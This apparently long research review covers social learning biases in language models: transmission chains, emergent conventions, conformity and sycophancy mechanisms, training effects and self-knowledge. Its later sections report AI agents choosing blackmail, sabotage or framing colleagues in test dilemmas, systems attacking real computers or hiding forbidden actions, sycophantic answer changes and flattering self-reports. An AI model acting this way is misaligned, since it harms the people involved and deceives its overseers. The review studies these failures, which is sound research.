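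They wanted to know whether different texts end up alike. If they do, there is what researchers on cultural change call an attractor, a form towards which repeated changes tend to lead. For each property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line across the chains:

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

When s is between −1 and 1, running the chain again and again leads to a fixed value:

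position of the attractor = I / (1 − s)

Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends its first chain at 0.1 and its second at 0.34, and further chains bring it closer to 0.5. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls towards the same value.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and nearly all texts ended with almost none, however toxic they were at first. Attractors were weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it, presumably because a less constrained task leaves more room for a model's own habits. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The first step often didn't predict the later ones. For example, when models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama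 3 8B's were much less toxic.

The strength of an attractor, 1 − s, measures how little a chain's final value depends on its starting value. A high strength doesn't necessarily mean that the texts were pulled toward a particular value. If a model ignored the text and wrote something random each time, s would be 0 and the attractor would count as perfectly strong. For toxicity there was a pull, since the texts gathered in a narrow peak near zero. But the positivity of texts from the two Llama models gathered around two different values, which a single attractor can't describe.

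In another comparison, the researchers ran chains with base models and with assistant versions of the same models. The assistants' texts ended up shorter and harder to read. Toxicity and positivity ended up at about the same levels in both, although the pull towards low toxicity was stronger in the assistants. The researchers suggest that the levels were similar because developers had already filtered the base models' training text.

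### What a 2026 model passes on

In *Lost Before Translation* (February 2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced. They told it to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, and repeated this 100 times. The model then wrote a version for a human reader. They ran 100 such chains for each text.

One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 of its details. The final texts were about 50 words long and kept about nine of those details, and most of the others disappeared in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and sums of money usually did. Quotations and cautious phrases disappeared fastest, and half of them were gone within three steps.

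Other chains changed the tone of a text more than its facts. Ten passages made the same points about artificial sweeteners but differed in how confident they sounded, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps, they were all close to 4.4. Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one of them remained.

When a text containing four arguments about a policy was passed along, the arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their content and the others kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy were preserved equally well. The persuasive arguments lost most of their advantage when each argument was passed along separately, so the model seems to have been selecting among them, much as people do when they hear both sides of a debate.

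The results on emotion fit the 2023 pattern least well. Five posts described the same job change, each with a different feeling. A second model judged which of the five feelings best described each later version. The table gives the share of versions that kept the original post's feeling.

| Feeling in the original post | After 100 steps between AIs | After rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
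| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety lasted well as posts passed between AIs, which is at least compatible with ChatGPT's preference for negative content. But disgust nearly vanished, although researchers count disgusting material among the kinds that people like to pass on, and *From Storytelling to Facebook* tested it as one of three such kinds. A hundred steps between AIs barely affected the anxious posts, but most of them became hopeful in a single step when the model wrote for a person.

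The scoring could explain part of the turn towards hope. The judge had to choose one of five feelings, and "hope" may have been the closest label for a bland message about a new job in another city. The posts that began with disgust ended up close to neutral on a separate scale of how positive they were. There was also only one post for each feeling.

Repeated rewriting by newer models therefore still removes detail and makes different texts more alike. It is less certain whether these models keep the particular preferences that ChatGPT had in 2023, because Ghafouri and Ferrara did not repeat those comparisons. Their results on emotion suggest that the preference for bad news is now weaker, at least when a model writes for people. The experiments also used different instructions. "Summarise", "continue" and "share the important parts" can each lead a model to make different changes, so an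 attractor depends on both the model and the instruction.

The task matters a great deal. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or AI agent at each stage. In this task, the AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on existing material, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the story. Human judges rated the AI stories as more creative, but those stories were more like one another. When a person did the planning and AI agents did the rest, the stories became more varied and stayed just as creative.

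### Conventions that nobody chose

Models can also learn in groups, each from many others. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) is a preliminary study in which ten agents rewrote their neighbours' stories for ten generations. The stories grew more alike in every network, and fastest when every agent could read all the others' stories, as in experiments with people.

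Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group agrees on something arbitrary. In their main experiment, two agents at a time, picked at random from a group of 24, each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five games, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models.

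At first the agents rarely matched. Then one letter spread until everyone used it, within about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Even groups of 200 reached agreement. Unlike the rules in the group chats and the simulated café, this convention didn't need anyone to enforce it, because agents who used a different letter automatically lost points.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, and the researchers studied this in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Without any history, Llama 3.1 70B had no clear favourite, choosing M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. But groups of these agents settled on M more often than on Q. The researchers call this a collective bias, which can arise without any individual bias.

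Tests of single agents with different histories showed how the preference for M begins. After one game, the model still favored neither letter. It nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after one that had not. The preference appeared in the third game. Agents that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 85% of the time. Unbiased agents with the reverse history would have chosen Q equally often, but these agents did so only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, agents chose M in 56% of third games. More agents then met partners who played M, which made M even more successful.

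Each agent was therefore biased, even though its first choice did not show it. Once an agent had a confusing enough history, it treated the two letters differently, which a test with an empty memory could not detect. As in the chain of newcomers who copy almost faithfully, a slight asymmetry in each learner can decide the outcome for the whole group. For developers, this means that a model that passes a bias test on its own may still produce a biased group.

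Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a convention could be overturned by adding agents that always played the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could do it. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent out of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 70B groups that had settled on Q drifted to M even without added agents.

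These agents learn from others, since they usually switched to a partner's letter after a failure. But copying a partner is a good way to score points in this game. The prompts also asked each agent to predict a player's next choice from the record of play, so the agent may have worked out the next move as an observer would. Because the agents knew nothing about their partners, the results can't show whether they prefer to learn from some partners over others.

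### Preferences about content and about people

In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) distinguish content biases, which concern what people copy, from biases that concern whom they copy, such as conformity and prestige bias. They describe conformity experiments that used groups. A simple chain is badly suited to studying conformity because each participant receives one version from one predecessor and cannot choose whom to copy. ChatGPT could reproduce every human preference for gossip and information about danger and still believe an unreliable source as readily as an expert.

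Content biases can matter for values too. A child who remembers a story about a thief can use it to work out why stealing is wrong. In people, a content bias can affect what they notice, remember or choose to tell. A language model in a chain has the whole story in its prompt, so even when it leaves out the seat in business class, it could still answer a question about the seat. The chains therefore measure what a model passes on, which may not be what it learns best.

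Researchers would have to change a model's weights to find out whether it learns some content more easily. They could train it on invented facts about people and about objects, each appearing equally often and in equally simple sentences, and test which it remembered better. Chains in which each model trains on the previous one's output come closer to this test. Perez and colleagues cite studies in which such chains sometimes collapsed towards the most likely outputs and lost rare ones. This is a preference for common outputs, which differs from a preference for social or threatening content.

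Acerbi and Stubbersfield explain ChatGPT's preferences by its training text, without assuming that it has any interest in the content. For centuries people have retold, copied and published the stories they found memorable, so the text a model trains on is itself the product of a very long transmission chain. A model that has learned how people usually summarise a story will keep a detail such as an affair because people usually keep it. This supports the weak form of the substitution claim, in which text teaches a model to reproduce what people do. The model may also have a disposition of its own, but the next reader gets the same summary either way.

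Researchers could study whom a model trusts by starting a chain with a story that attributes half of its details to a respected doctor and half to a stranger. They could swap the two in other chains and see whose details last longer. This would work beyond the first few steps only if the models kept the source of each detail, and they tend to drop sources. In the library article, councilman Robert Tran voted against the plan and warned that it would cost too much. When Ghafouri and Ferrara gave people the version that had passed through 100 steps, only 1% could identify who had opposed the plan. Readers also rated the rewritten passages about sweeteners as more credible than the originals. Even a reader who is good at choosing whom to trust can't check a person's record without knowing who made the claim.

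## What pretraining and later training each contribute

The substitution claim is about pretraining, but almost all the models tested so far were assistants, which had also gone through post-training. An assistant that follows a majority may have learned to do so from human writing, or from the demonstrations and ratings used in post-training. Researchers can tell these sources apart by comparing an assistant with its own base model, by swapping the post-training between two base models, or by checking whether the parts of the network that produce a tendency already exist before post-training.

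### Base models and their assistants

Zhu and colleagues tested conformity in the base and assistant versions of models from four families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Mistral. Both versions took the same multiple-choice test, in which the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. In every family, the base model conformed more than the assistant. The gap was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and small for Qwen2 and Mistral, which conformed little to begin with.

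So post-training did not create the conformity in this test. That may be weaker support for the substitution claim than it first appears, because the difference between base models and assistants may come from the repeated answers. A base model only continues text, while post-training teaches a model to answer the question in front of it. This would reduce the effect of a column of identical answers even in a model with no tendency to follow people. One of Zhu and colleagues' remedies replaced the column with a one-sentence summary from the organiser, which would be a good way to check. If base models still conformed more than assistants after reading only the summary, repetition could not explain the gap.

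The two versions may also have faced somewhat different questions, because each had to resist the group only on questions it had answered correctly alone.

### How a stated opinion travels through the network

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for agreement with a user. They concentrated on attention heads, small components that move information from earlier words in the prompt to later positions. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them, spread over 32 layers.

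The researchers gave the model science questions with four options, once alone and once after the user had said something like "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. Of the questions the model clearly knew, 32.8% had at least one wrong option that the user could talk it into. On these questions, the researchers replaced one head's output with what the same head had produced without the user's remark. They then measured how much of the right answer's lead came back:

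effect of a head = (lead after the swap − lead with the remark) / (lead without the remark − lead with the remark)

The lead is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. Suppose the lead is 4 without the remark and −2 with it, and swapping one head's output raises the lead to −1.4. The swap recovers 0.6 of the 6 points lost, so that head has an effect of 0.1.

Information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12, but the model's answer became fixed only after layer 16. A few attention heads in the earlier layers moved most of this information. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the four strongest heads, the model agreed with the user on 13.5% of the questions, down from 100%.

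These opinion heads do more than copy a letter. When the user described hydrogen only as the lightest and most abundant element, without giving its name or letter, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before. None of the ten worked like the heads that continue repeated text, so this kind of agreement, unlike some of the conformity to peers, is probably not repetition.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same heads in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A base model has no user, and "I" and "you" in its prompt need not refer to anyone in particular, so the researchers replaced the user's remark with the statement "The answer is (B)" and retested the assistant with the same wording. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions. The assistant's ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. The later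 heads, which retrieve the answer, hardly changed, with averages of 0.118 and 0.117.

Post-training roughly doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. Each effect is measured as a share of the total shift in the lead, so these heads account for about twice as large a share of that shift, which does not imply that the assistant gives in twice as often. Choosing heads because they are strong in the assistant also exaggerates the difference. Across all the early heads, effects grew by about a third. The comparison covers only one small model, though the researchers found opinion heads in assistants from two other families.

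### Peers and users

Post-training weakened conformity to peers in one comparison but strengthened heads that carry an opinion in the other. Both results can be right, because the first comparison measured how often models gave in and the second measured which heads were involved when they did. Following peers and agreeing with a user may also be different tendencies that post-training affects differently.

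They overlap to some extent. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed the same false claims to different sources. Models followed the claims even when the user had not made them. An expert, a reference work or several independent sources that agreed swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did. The official result of a lookup tool was especially influential, and it had nearly as much effect on most models when the user merely reported it. But a user's unsupported claim had more influence than the same claim from a neutral third party.

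On this evidence, much of models' apparent agreement with users comes from weighing the user's answer as evidence, as does much of their conformity to peers, but models also show some extra deference to users. That extra deference plausibly comes from post-training, which rewards answers that people like. The comparison with the base model cannot confirm this, because its prompts asserted an answer without attributing it to anyone. It shows only that post-training strengthened the response to an answer asserted in the prompt.

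Agreement with a user seems to involve more than one process. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without offering an alternative, only four of the ten strongest heads matched those that carried a stated opinion. Several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. After the question, Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it could answer correctly, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Asking "Are you sure?" may be closer to social pressure than stating an opinion is, because it gives the model no other answer to adopt, but it is also weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

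Chen and colleagues found that disabling a small set of opinion heads in Llama removed most of its agreement with the user and left its accuracy on plain questions nearly intact. Disabling these heads and then repeating the experiment with peers would help to show whether sycophancy and conformity to peers share a mechanism. If conformity fell as sharply as agreement with the user did, they would share one. If it barely changed, developers could not expect reducing sycophancy to make models more independent of one another.

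### Swapping the later training

Comparing one base model with one assistant cannot show how much the outcome depends on which base model was used. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's fine-tuning data. One dataset, Flan, turns more than a thousand language tasks into single instructions with answers, while the other, Tulu-2, consists of longer conversations. They trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples.

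The researchers tested the resulting 12 models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. The anchoring test, for example, asks a manager what share of some resources to allocate. In one version, an earlier question mentions 74%. The difference between the answers to the two versions gives a score from −1 to 1, which is positive when the bias is in the usual human direction. A model's 32 scores form its bias pattern, and the researchers calculated the distance between each pair of patterns.

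The average distance was 1.18 between models that came from the same base model and 1.33 between models from different ones. The difference was smaller for fine-tuning data, with averages of 1.24 for models that shared it and 1.28 for those that did not. Pretraining therefore had the larger influence, though the groups overlapped a good deal. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored only 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03.

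Itzhak and colleagues saved computing power by training only a limited set of added weights, which might preserve more of a base model's habits than full fine-tuning would. But they found the same pattern in six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

Pretraining also influenced biases that the base models hardly showed, such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, T5 scored −0.03 and OLMo 0.04 before fine-tuning. After each model's usual fine-tuning, T5's score rose to 0.50 and OLMo's fell to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between the two, most of the resulting models' scores still moved in the direction typical of their base model.

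This resembles what inborn biases do for children, because the two models received the same later training and ended up different. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so their pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. The later training in the main experiment used only example answers, while current assistants also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could change them more.

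Few of the 32 biases involve social learning. The closest are the bandwagon effect (adopting a belief or action because others have) and in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group). Their scores in the three training runs were as follows.

| Base model and fine-tuning data | Bandwagon effect | In-group bias |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 |
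| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 |
| T5, Flan | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 |

Runs that differed only in their random seed often gave very different scores. T5 trained on Flan had almost no in-group bias in two runs and a strong one in the third. For both biases, the average difference between the two base models is smaller than the gap between those runs, so the study's main finding may not apply to these biases. Most research on social biases in language models tests a single finished version of each model, so some of the differences it reports between models could be due to random variation in training.

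### Learning that outlasts the prompt

Children's biases matter because they affect what children remember. If a girl's grandmother tells her that the animal with the short trunk is a tapir, she may still know it years later, even if she has forgotten who told her. A model can show a similar preference for good sources within a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted each other and found that they consistently favoured more credible sources. But a preference that works only in context doesn't affect what the model knows in the next conversation.

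The substitution claim depends more on whether a model also learns more from some sources than others while its weights are changing, because developers teach values mostly by changing the weights. A bias that works only in context would not affect that training.

For majorities, the mathematics of pretraining gives a first answer. Suppose that 70% of the texts about a village say its people greet each other with the right hand and 30% say the left, and that nothing else distinguishes the texts. If the network gives "right" a probability of p, its average penalty is

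average loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This comes to 0.76 if p is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.61, if p is 0.7. Pretraining therefore rewards a network for matching each option's share. In Boyd and Richerson's formula, this means D is 0, so a model that has learned its training text perfectly has no conformist bias towards what the text contains.

A bias can still appear when the model writes. Most systems have a temperature setting, T, which changes the probabilities in the same way as the flexible formula for conformist transmission, with f equal to 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70% becomes about 84%. Lowering the temperature therefore produces conformist copying from a model that learned to copy proportionally.

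Post-training can also make common answers more common. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied why assistants give such similar answers to open-ended requests. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the subjects they planned to test. When they then asked the model for metaphors about time, among other things, its most common answer by a clear margin compared time to a river, although no training example had done so.

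Next, the researchers added a single example about each subject. When the example used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors, depending on the subject. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and still wrote about a river 48% of the time. It adopted the sandwich comparison only after the researchers had repeated it five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens preferences from pretraining but does not introduce new ones. But the effect of repetition suggests a weaker conclusion, that introducing a new preference takes more examples than strengthening an existing one.

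If social learning biases behave the same way, developers would find it much easier to strengthen one that the model already had from pretraining than to add a new one. In a preliminary analysis, however, how often a metaphor appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which one the model would favour.

### Learning more from a reliable source

Pretraining rewards a network for distinguishing between sources. An accurate encyclopedia article helps it predict other texts much more than a careless forum post does. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model can detect this difference and then learn more from the better source.

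They trained Pythia, a small model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about famous people, most of whom were given made-up names such as "xyz". Separate statements linked the made-up names to famous people. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, representing two sources. Statements with the first string always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, when a statement with the first string linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

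In the next stage, the model trained on new statements from both sources, all of them true, with no questions to check them against. The researchers then asked it about the new names. The model did better on names from the source that had been reliable before, even though it had learned to predict the wording of both sources' statements equally well. It was more likely to treat the reliable source's content as true when answering questions.

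This experiment comes closest of these to a child's selective trust. A source's record of reliability changed how much the model later learned from it, and that record was stored in the weights rather than given in the prompt. The effect was small, but it grew with model size and with how consistently each string had signalled reliability. It first became noticeable at about a billion weights, and today's leading models are far larger.

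One result doesn't fit this account well. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the person behind a name, it did better on statements from a completely new source than on those from the reliable one. Even if the model had learned mainly to discount the unreliable source, that would not explain why it did worse with the reliable source than with a new one. The researchers could not explain this, but the model did do better with the reliable source when they combined the two stages of training.

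*Believe It or Not* (2025) looked for a similar effect with more natural cues. It trained models on invented documents that presented a false fact as true, and varied how credible the people and institutions in them seemed. Their credibility did not greatly affect how strongly the models came to believe the fact. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with the rest of the invented world and stated the fact clearly and directly. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but the rewritten documents were often more generic too.

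The results may differ because the models had different cues about which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had just seen one source be right every time and the other be wrong every time. In *Believe It or Not*, the models had to rely on what they had learned about professors and institutes in pretraining. The substitution claim depends on effects that come from pretraining, so the weak result in *Believe It or Not* counts against it.

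This may be weak evidence, however, because the invented documents all supported the same false fact, and a source's standing matters less when nobody contradicts it. The children in the naming experiments always heard two speakers who disagreed. A fairer test would train a model on a respected journal and a careless blog that contradict each other about an invented country, with both appearing equally often and written in the same style. The researchers would then ask the model about the country without mentioning either source. If it trusts selectively, as children do, it should mostly give the journal's answers.

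### Which lessons about values carry over

A model trained to behave well could learn either a narrow lesson or a broad one, like the child punished for stealing in Alexander's example. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching the broad lesson to Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model.

They tested it with fictional dilemmas in which the model works as an agent and has both a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Before any extra training, the model chose the unethical way 22% of the time. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of training.

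| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on about ten thousand examples of good behaviour, in dilemmas much like those in the test, helped surprisingly little. In these examples the assistant often just did its task and ignored the chance to misbehave. A learner could easily miss the point, as a child might when watching an adult walk past an open till. To produce better examples, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote, such as to oppose deception and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. In the new answers, the assistant weighed the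 ethics of the situation as well as doing the right thing.

The advice was the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

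This model saw thousands of good decisions and learned little until someone spelled out the reasons, whereas a child, according to natural pedagogy, can draw a general lesson from a single demonstration. This contrast doesn't show that the model lacked something children bring to a lesson, because children hear plenty of reasons too, and nobody has tested what they would learn from ten thousand examples without explanations.

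Another experiment suggests a larger role for pretraining. Claude misbehaved more often in the test when the prompt gave the AI a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model relies on what pretraining taught it about AIs, much of it probably from science fiction. So they trained a base model further on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In other experiments with similar documents, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

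The behavior of AIs in stories influenced how this AI behaved, much as children infer how one ought to act from how people do act. The result would also be unsurprising from a system that predicts how a story about an AI will continue. After training on the constitution, the model still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model had not fully identified with the Claude character.

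Kutasov and colleagues showed that documents teach a model facts about Claude better than conversations do. Some of their documents said that Anthropic wants Claude to be a certain way, others that Claude tends to be that way, and others that Claude prefers it. The same documents could test for a social learning bias. If documents saying that Claude tends to do something changed the model's behaviour as much as documents saying that Anthropic wants it to, the model would be treating a habit as a rule, as preschoolers do.

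None of these experiments measured the models' social learning biases before the lessons began, so they cannot show whether such biases help a model apply a lesson to new situations. Researchers could test this by adapting Itzhak and colleagues' method. They would give the same lessons about honesty to several base models that differ in how much they learn from reliable sources, and repeat each training run to allow for chance. If the biases work as they do in children, models with stronger biases should be more honest in situations the lessons never covered.

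For now, it seems hard to teach a model lessons that generalise widely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen narrow learning in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

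## Whether the models have the biases or only simulate people who do

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have learned only how its character behaves in one kind of story. The substitution claim promises more than that, and its full argument has four steps:

1. Human writing records people learning from one another in biased ways. They side with majorities, believe people with a good record and treat a group's habits as rules.
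2. A network can't predict this writing well without modelling those biases.
3. Once developers have turned the network into an assistant, it acts on the biases it has modelled.
4. The biases then guide the assistant towards the values of the people it learns from.

The weak form of the claim needs only the first two steps, while the strong form needs all four.

### From text to a model of people

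Human writing contains many examples of biased social learning, but it records some biases better than others. Hardly anyone except developmental psychologists writes about what a nine-month-old looks at after an adult greets it. People rarely mention hanging their coats where everyone else does, while novelists often write about characters who defy the crowd. A model trained on this writing could therefore learn a distorted estimate of how often people conform.

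Predicting Anna's soup takes little insight into people, but continuing other stories takes more. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story this way, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

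Base models can predict people's behaviour better than assistants can. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), an essay arguing that much of alignment comes from pretraining, describes a study that compared the two on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people could return favours or retaliate, base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. Assistants predicted better in games that people played only once. Models evidently learn a good deal in pretraining about how people respond to one another, and post-training seems to hide some of it.

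A language model can simulate people's behaviour and still be wrong about its causes. One model reproduced the point at which Milgram's participants tended to quit, but later models got the effect of an agreeable personality backwards.

### Five tests of a disposition

A model that can predict a bias may or may not act on it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses philosophers who hold that believing or desiring something means having certain dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. One of them, Robert Stalnaker, holds that wanting something means being inclined to do what would probably achieve it if one's beliefs were correct. On a view like this, a girl can trust her grandmother about animals without any particular feeling, as long as she asks her grandmother, believes her over her uncle, and would do the same at the zoo as at home.

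One experiment covers only one of these circumstances. Five tests, taken together, would give a better idea of whether a model has a disposition.

If a model has a bias itself, rather than only simulating people who do, the bias should appear when the model answers as itself. Models with no character to play still gave up correct answers to follow a group. They also believed the better forecaster, and the two leading models adjusted to the rules of a group chat. The evidence is weaker for obedience, since simulated teachers usually went on to 450 volts, but most models that received the orders themselves did not.

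A bias that a model really has should also appear in situations unlike any well-known experiment, because models have read about those. Researchers have barely tested conformity this way, since nearly all the prompts resemble Asch's classroom. The evidence on trust is better because the forecasters' village was invented. Deference to a boss appeared in an ordinary task, buying toner, but in the simulated café, which had unfamiliar rules, even the best model succeeded in little more than half of the tests.

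A stable tendency should persist when the format changes, but all four of these changed with it. Conformity fell when one sentence replaced a column of identical answers. Claude Sonnet 5 chose well when it could learn about a partner through an audit, but not when it could learn the same thing by dividing up the work. DeepSeek-V3 obeyed far more often when it could no longer see its own objections. The newcomer in the debates rarely picked up the group's rule until the researchers added a second step that rewrote its messages.

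A model's behavior should also match what it says about itself. Qwen2-72B almost never acknowledged that a group had influenced it, and several models condemned the shocks they had just given. Some models were too casual in chats that called for titles and surnames, even though their knowledge of human manners is better than most people's. Almost no studies make this comparison for trust.

Finally, the tendency should respond to the cues and costs that matter to children. Models favour accurate informants, much as four-year-olds do. But one truthful partner did little to stop them from following a wrong majority, and in the café they learned from their own penalties but hardly at all from watching others. They complied somewhat more with people of higher rank, though nobody has checked whether they would limit a head chef's authority to the kitchen, as children limit a principal's to the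 school.

Of the four, selective trust has the best claim to be a disposition and obedience the weakest.

### What models say about themselves

Researchers have the most evidence on whether models behave as they describe themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 assistants one questionnaire on five broad personality traits, including agreeableness and openness, and another on self-control. The models then did five tasks in which people's behaviour is linked to these traits. In one, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned rewards and bad cards brought penalties. In another, adapted from Asch, they answered moral dilemmas alone and then again after a user gave the opposite opinion. The researchers ran each model 27 times, varying the prompt, the temperature and the random seed.

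Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Across all links, significant or not, the larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance.

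Han and colleagues also found that telling the models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. Post-training affected the models' self-descriptions too. Assistants' scores on the five traits varied 40% less than base models' scores.

Part of the mismatch may come from the method. The analysis compared different runs of the same model, which is like asking whether one person takes more risks on the days when they call themselves daring. A model that gave in to users equally often in every run would show no correlation, even though its disposition was stable. Broad traits also predict people's particular actions poorly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the correlations rarely exceed 0.2.

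Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over the cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions and attitudes predicted behaviour about as well as intentions do in people. The average correlation was 0.40 on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which measured stereotyping, the models stereotyped more when they reported a stronger intention to avoid it.

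When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the models' stated intentions matched their behaviour less closely. For giving in to others' opinions, the correlation between the two fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The stated intentions were fairly similar in both versions but the behaviour was not, apparently because having the stated intention in the prompt had influenced the behaviour. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still behaved as they had said they would.

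People also benefit from having their own words in front of them. Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted the group better after writing down their answers, but they had formed a judgment about the lines before they wrote anything. Most of the models show little sign of having had a tendency to resist or give in before the questionnaire.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know in which situations they are likely to misbehave. For sycophancy, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each academic subject when a user objected, then asked the model to estimate these rates. Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0% for every subject.

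The study covered nine evaluations and 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The table shows how well different estimates predicted a model's behaviour on average.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
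| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' estimates evidently reflected some information about how AI assistants behave, but almost none specific to the model itself. The frontier models were no better in this respect. Asking models about themselves instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering, and lowered their estimates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

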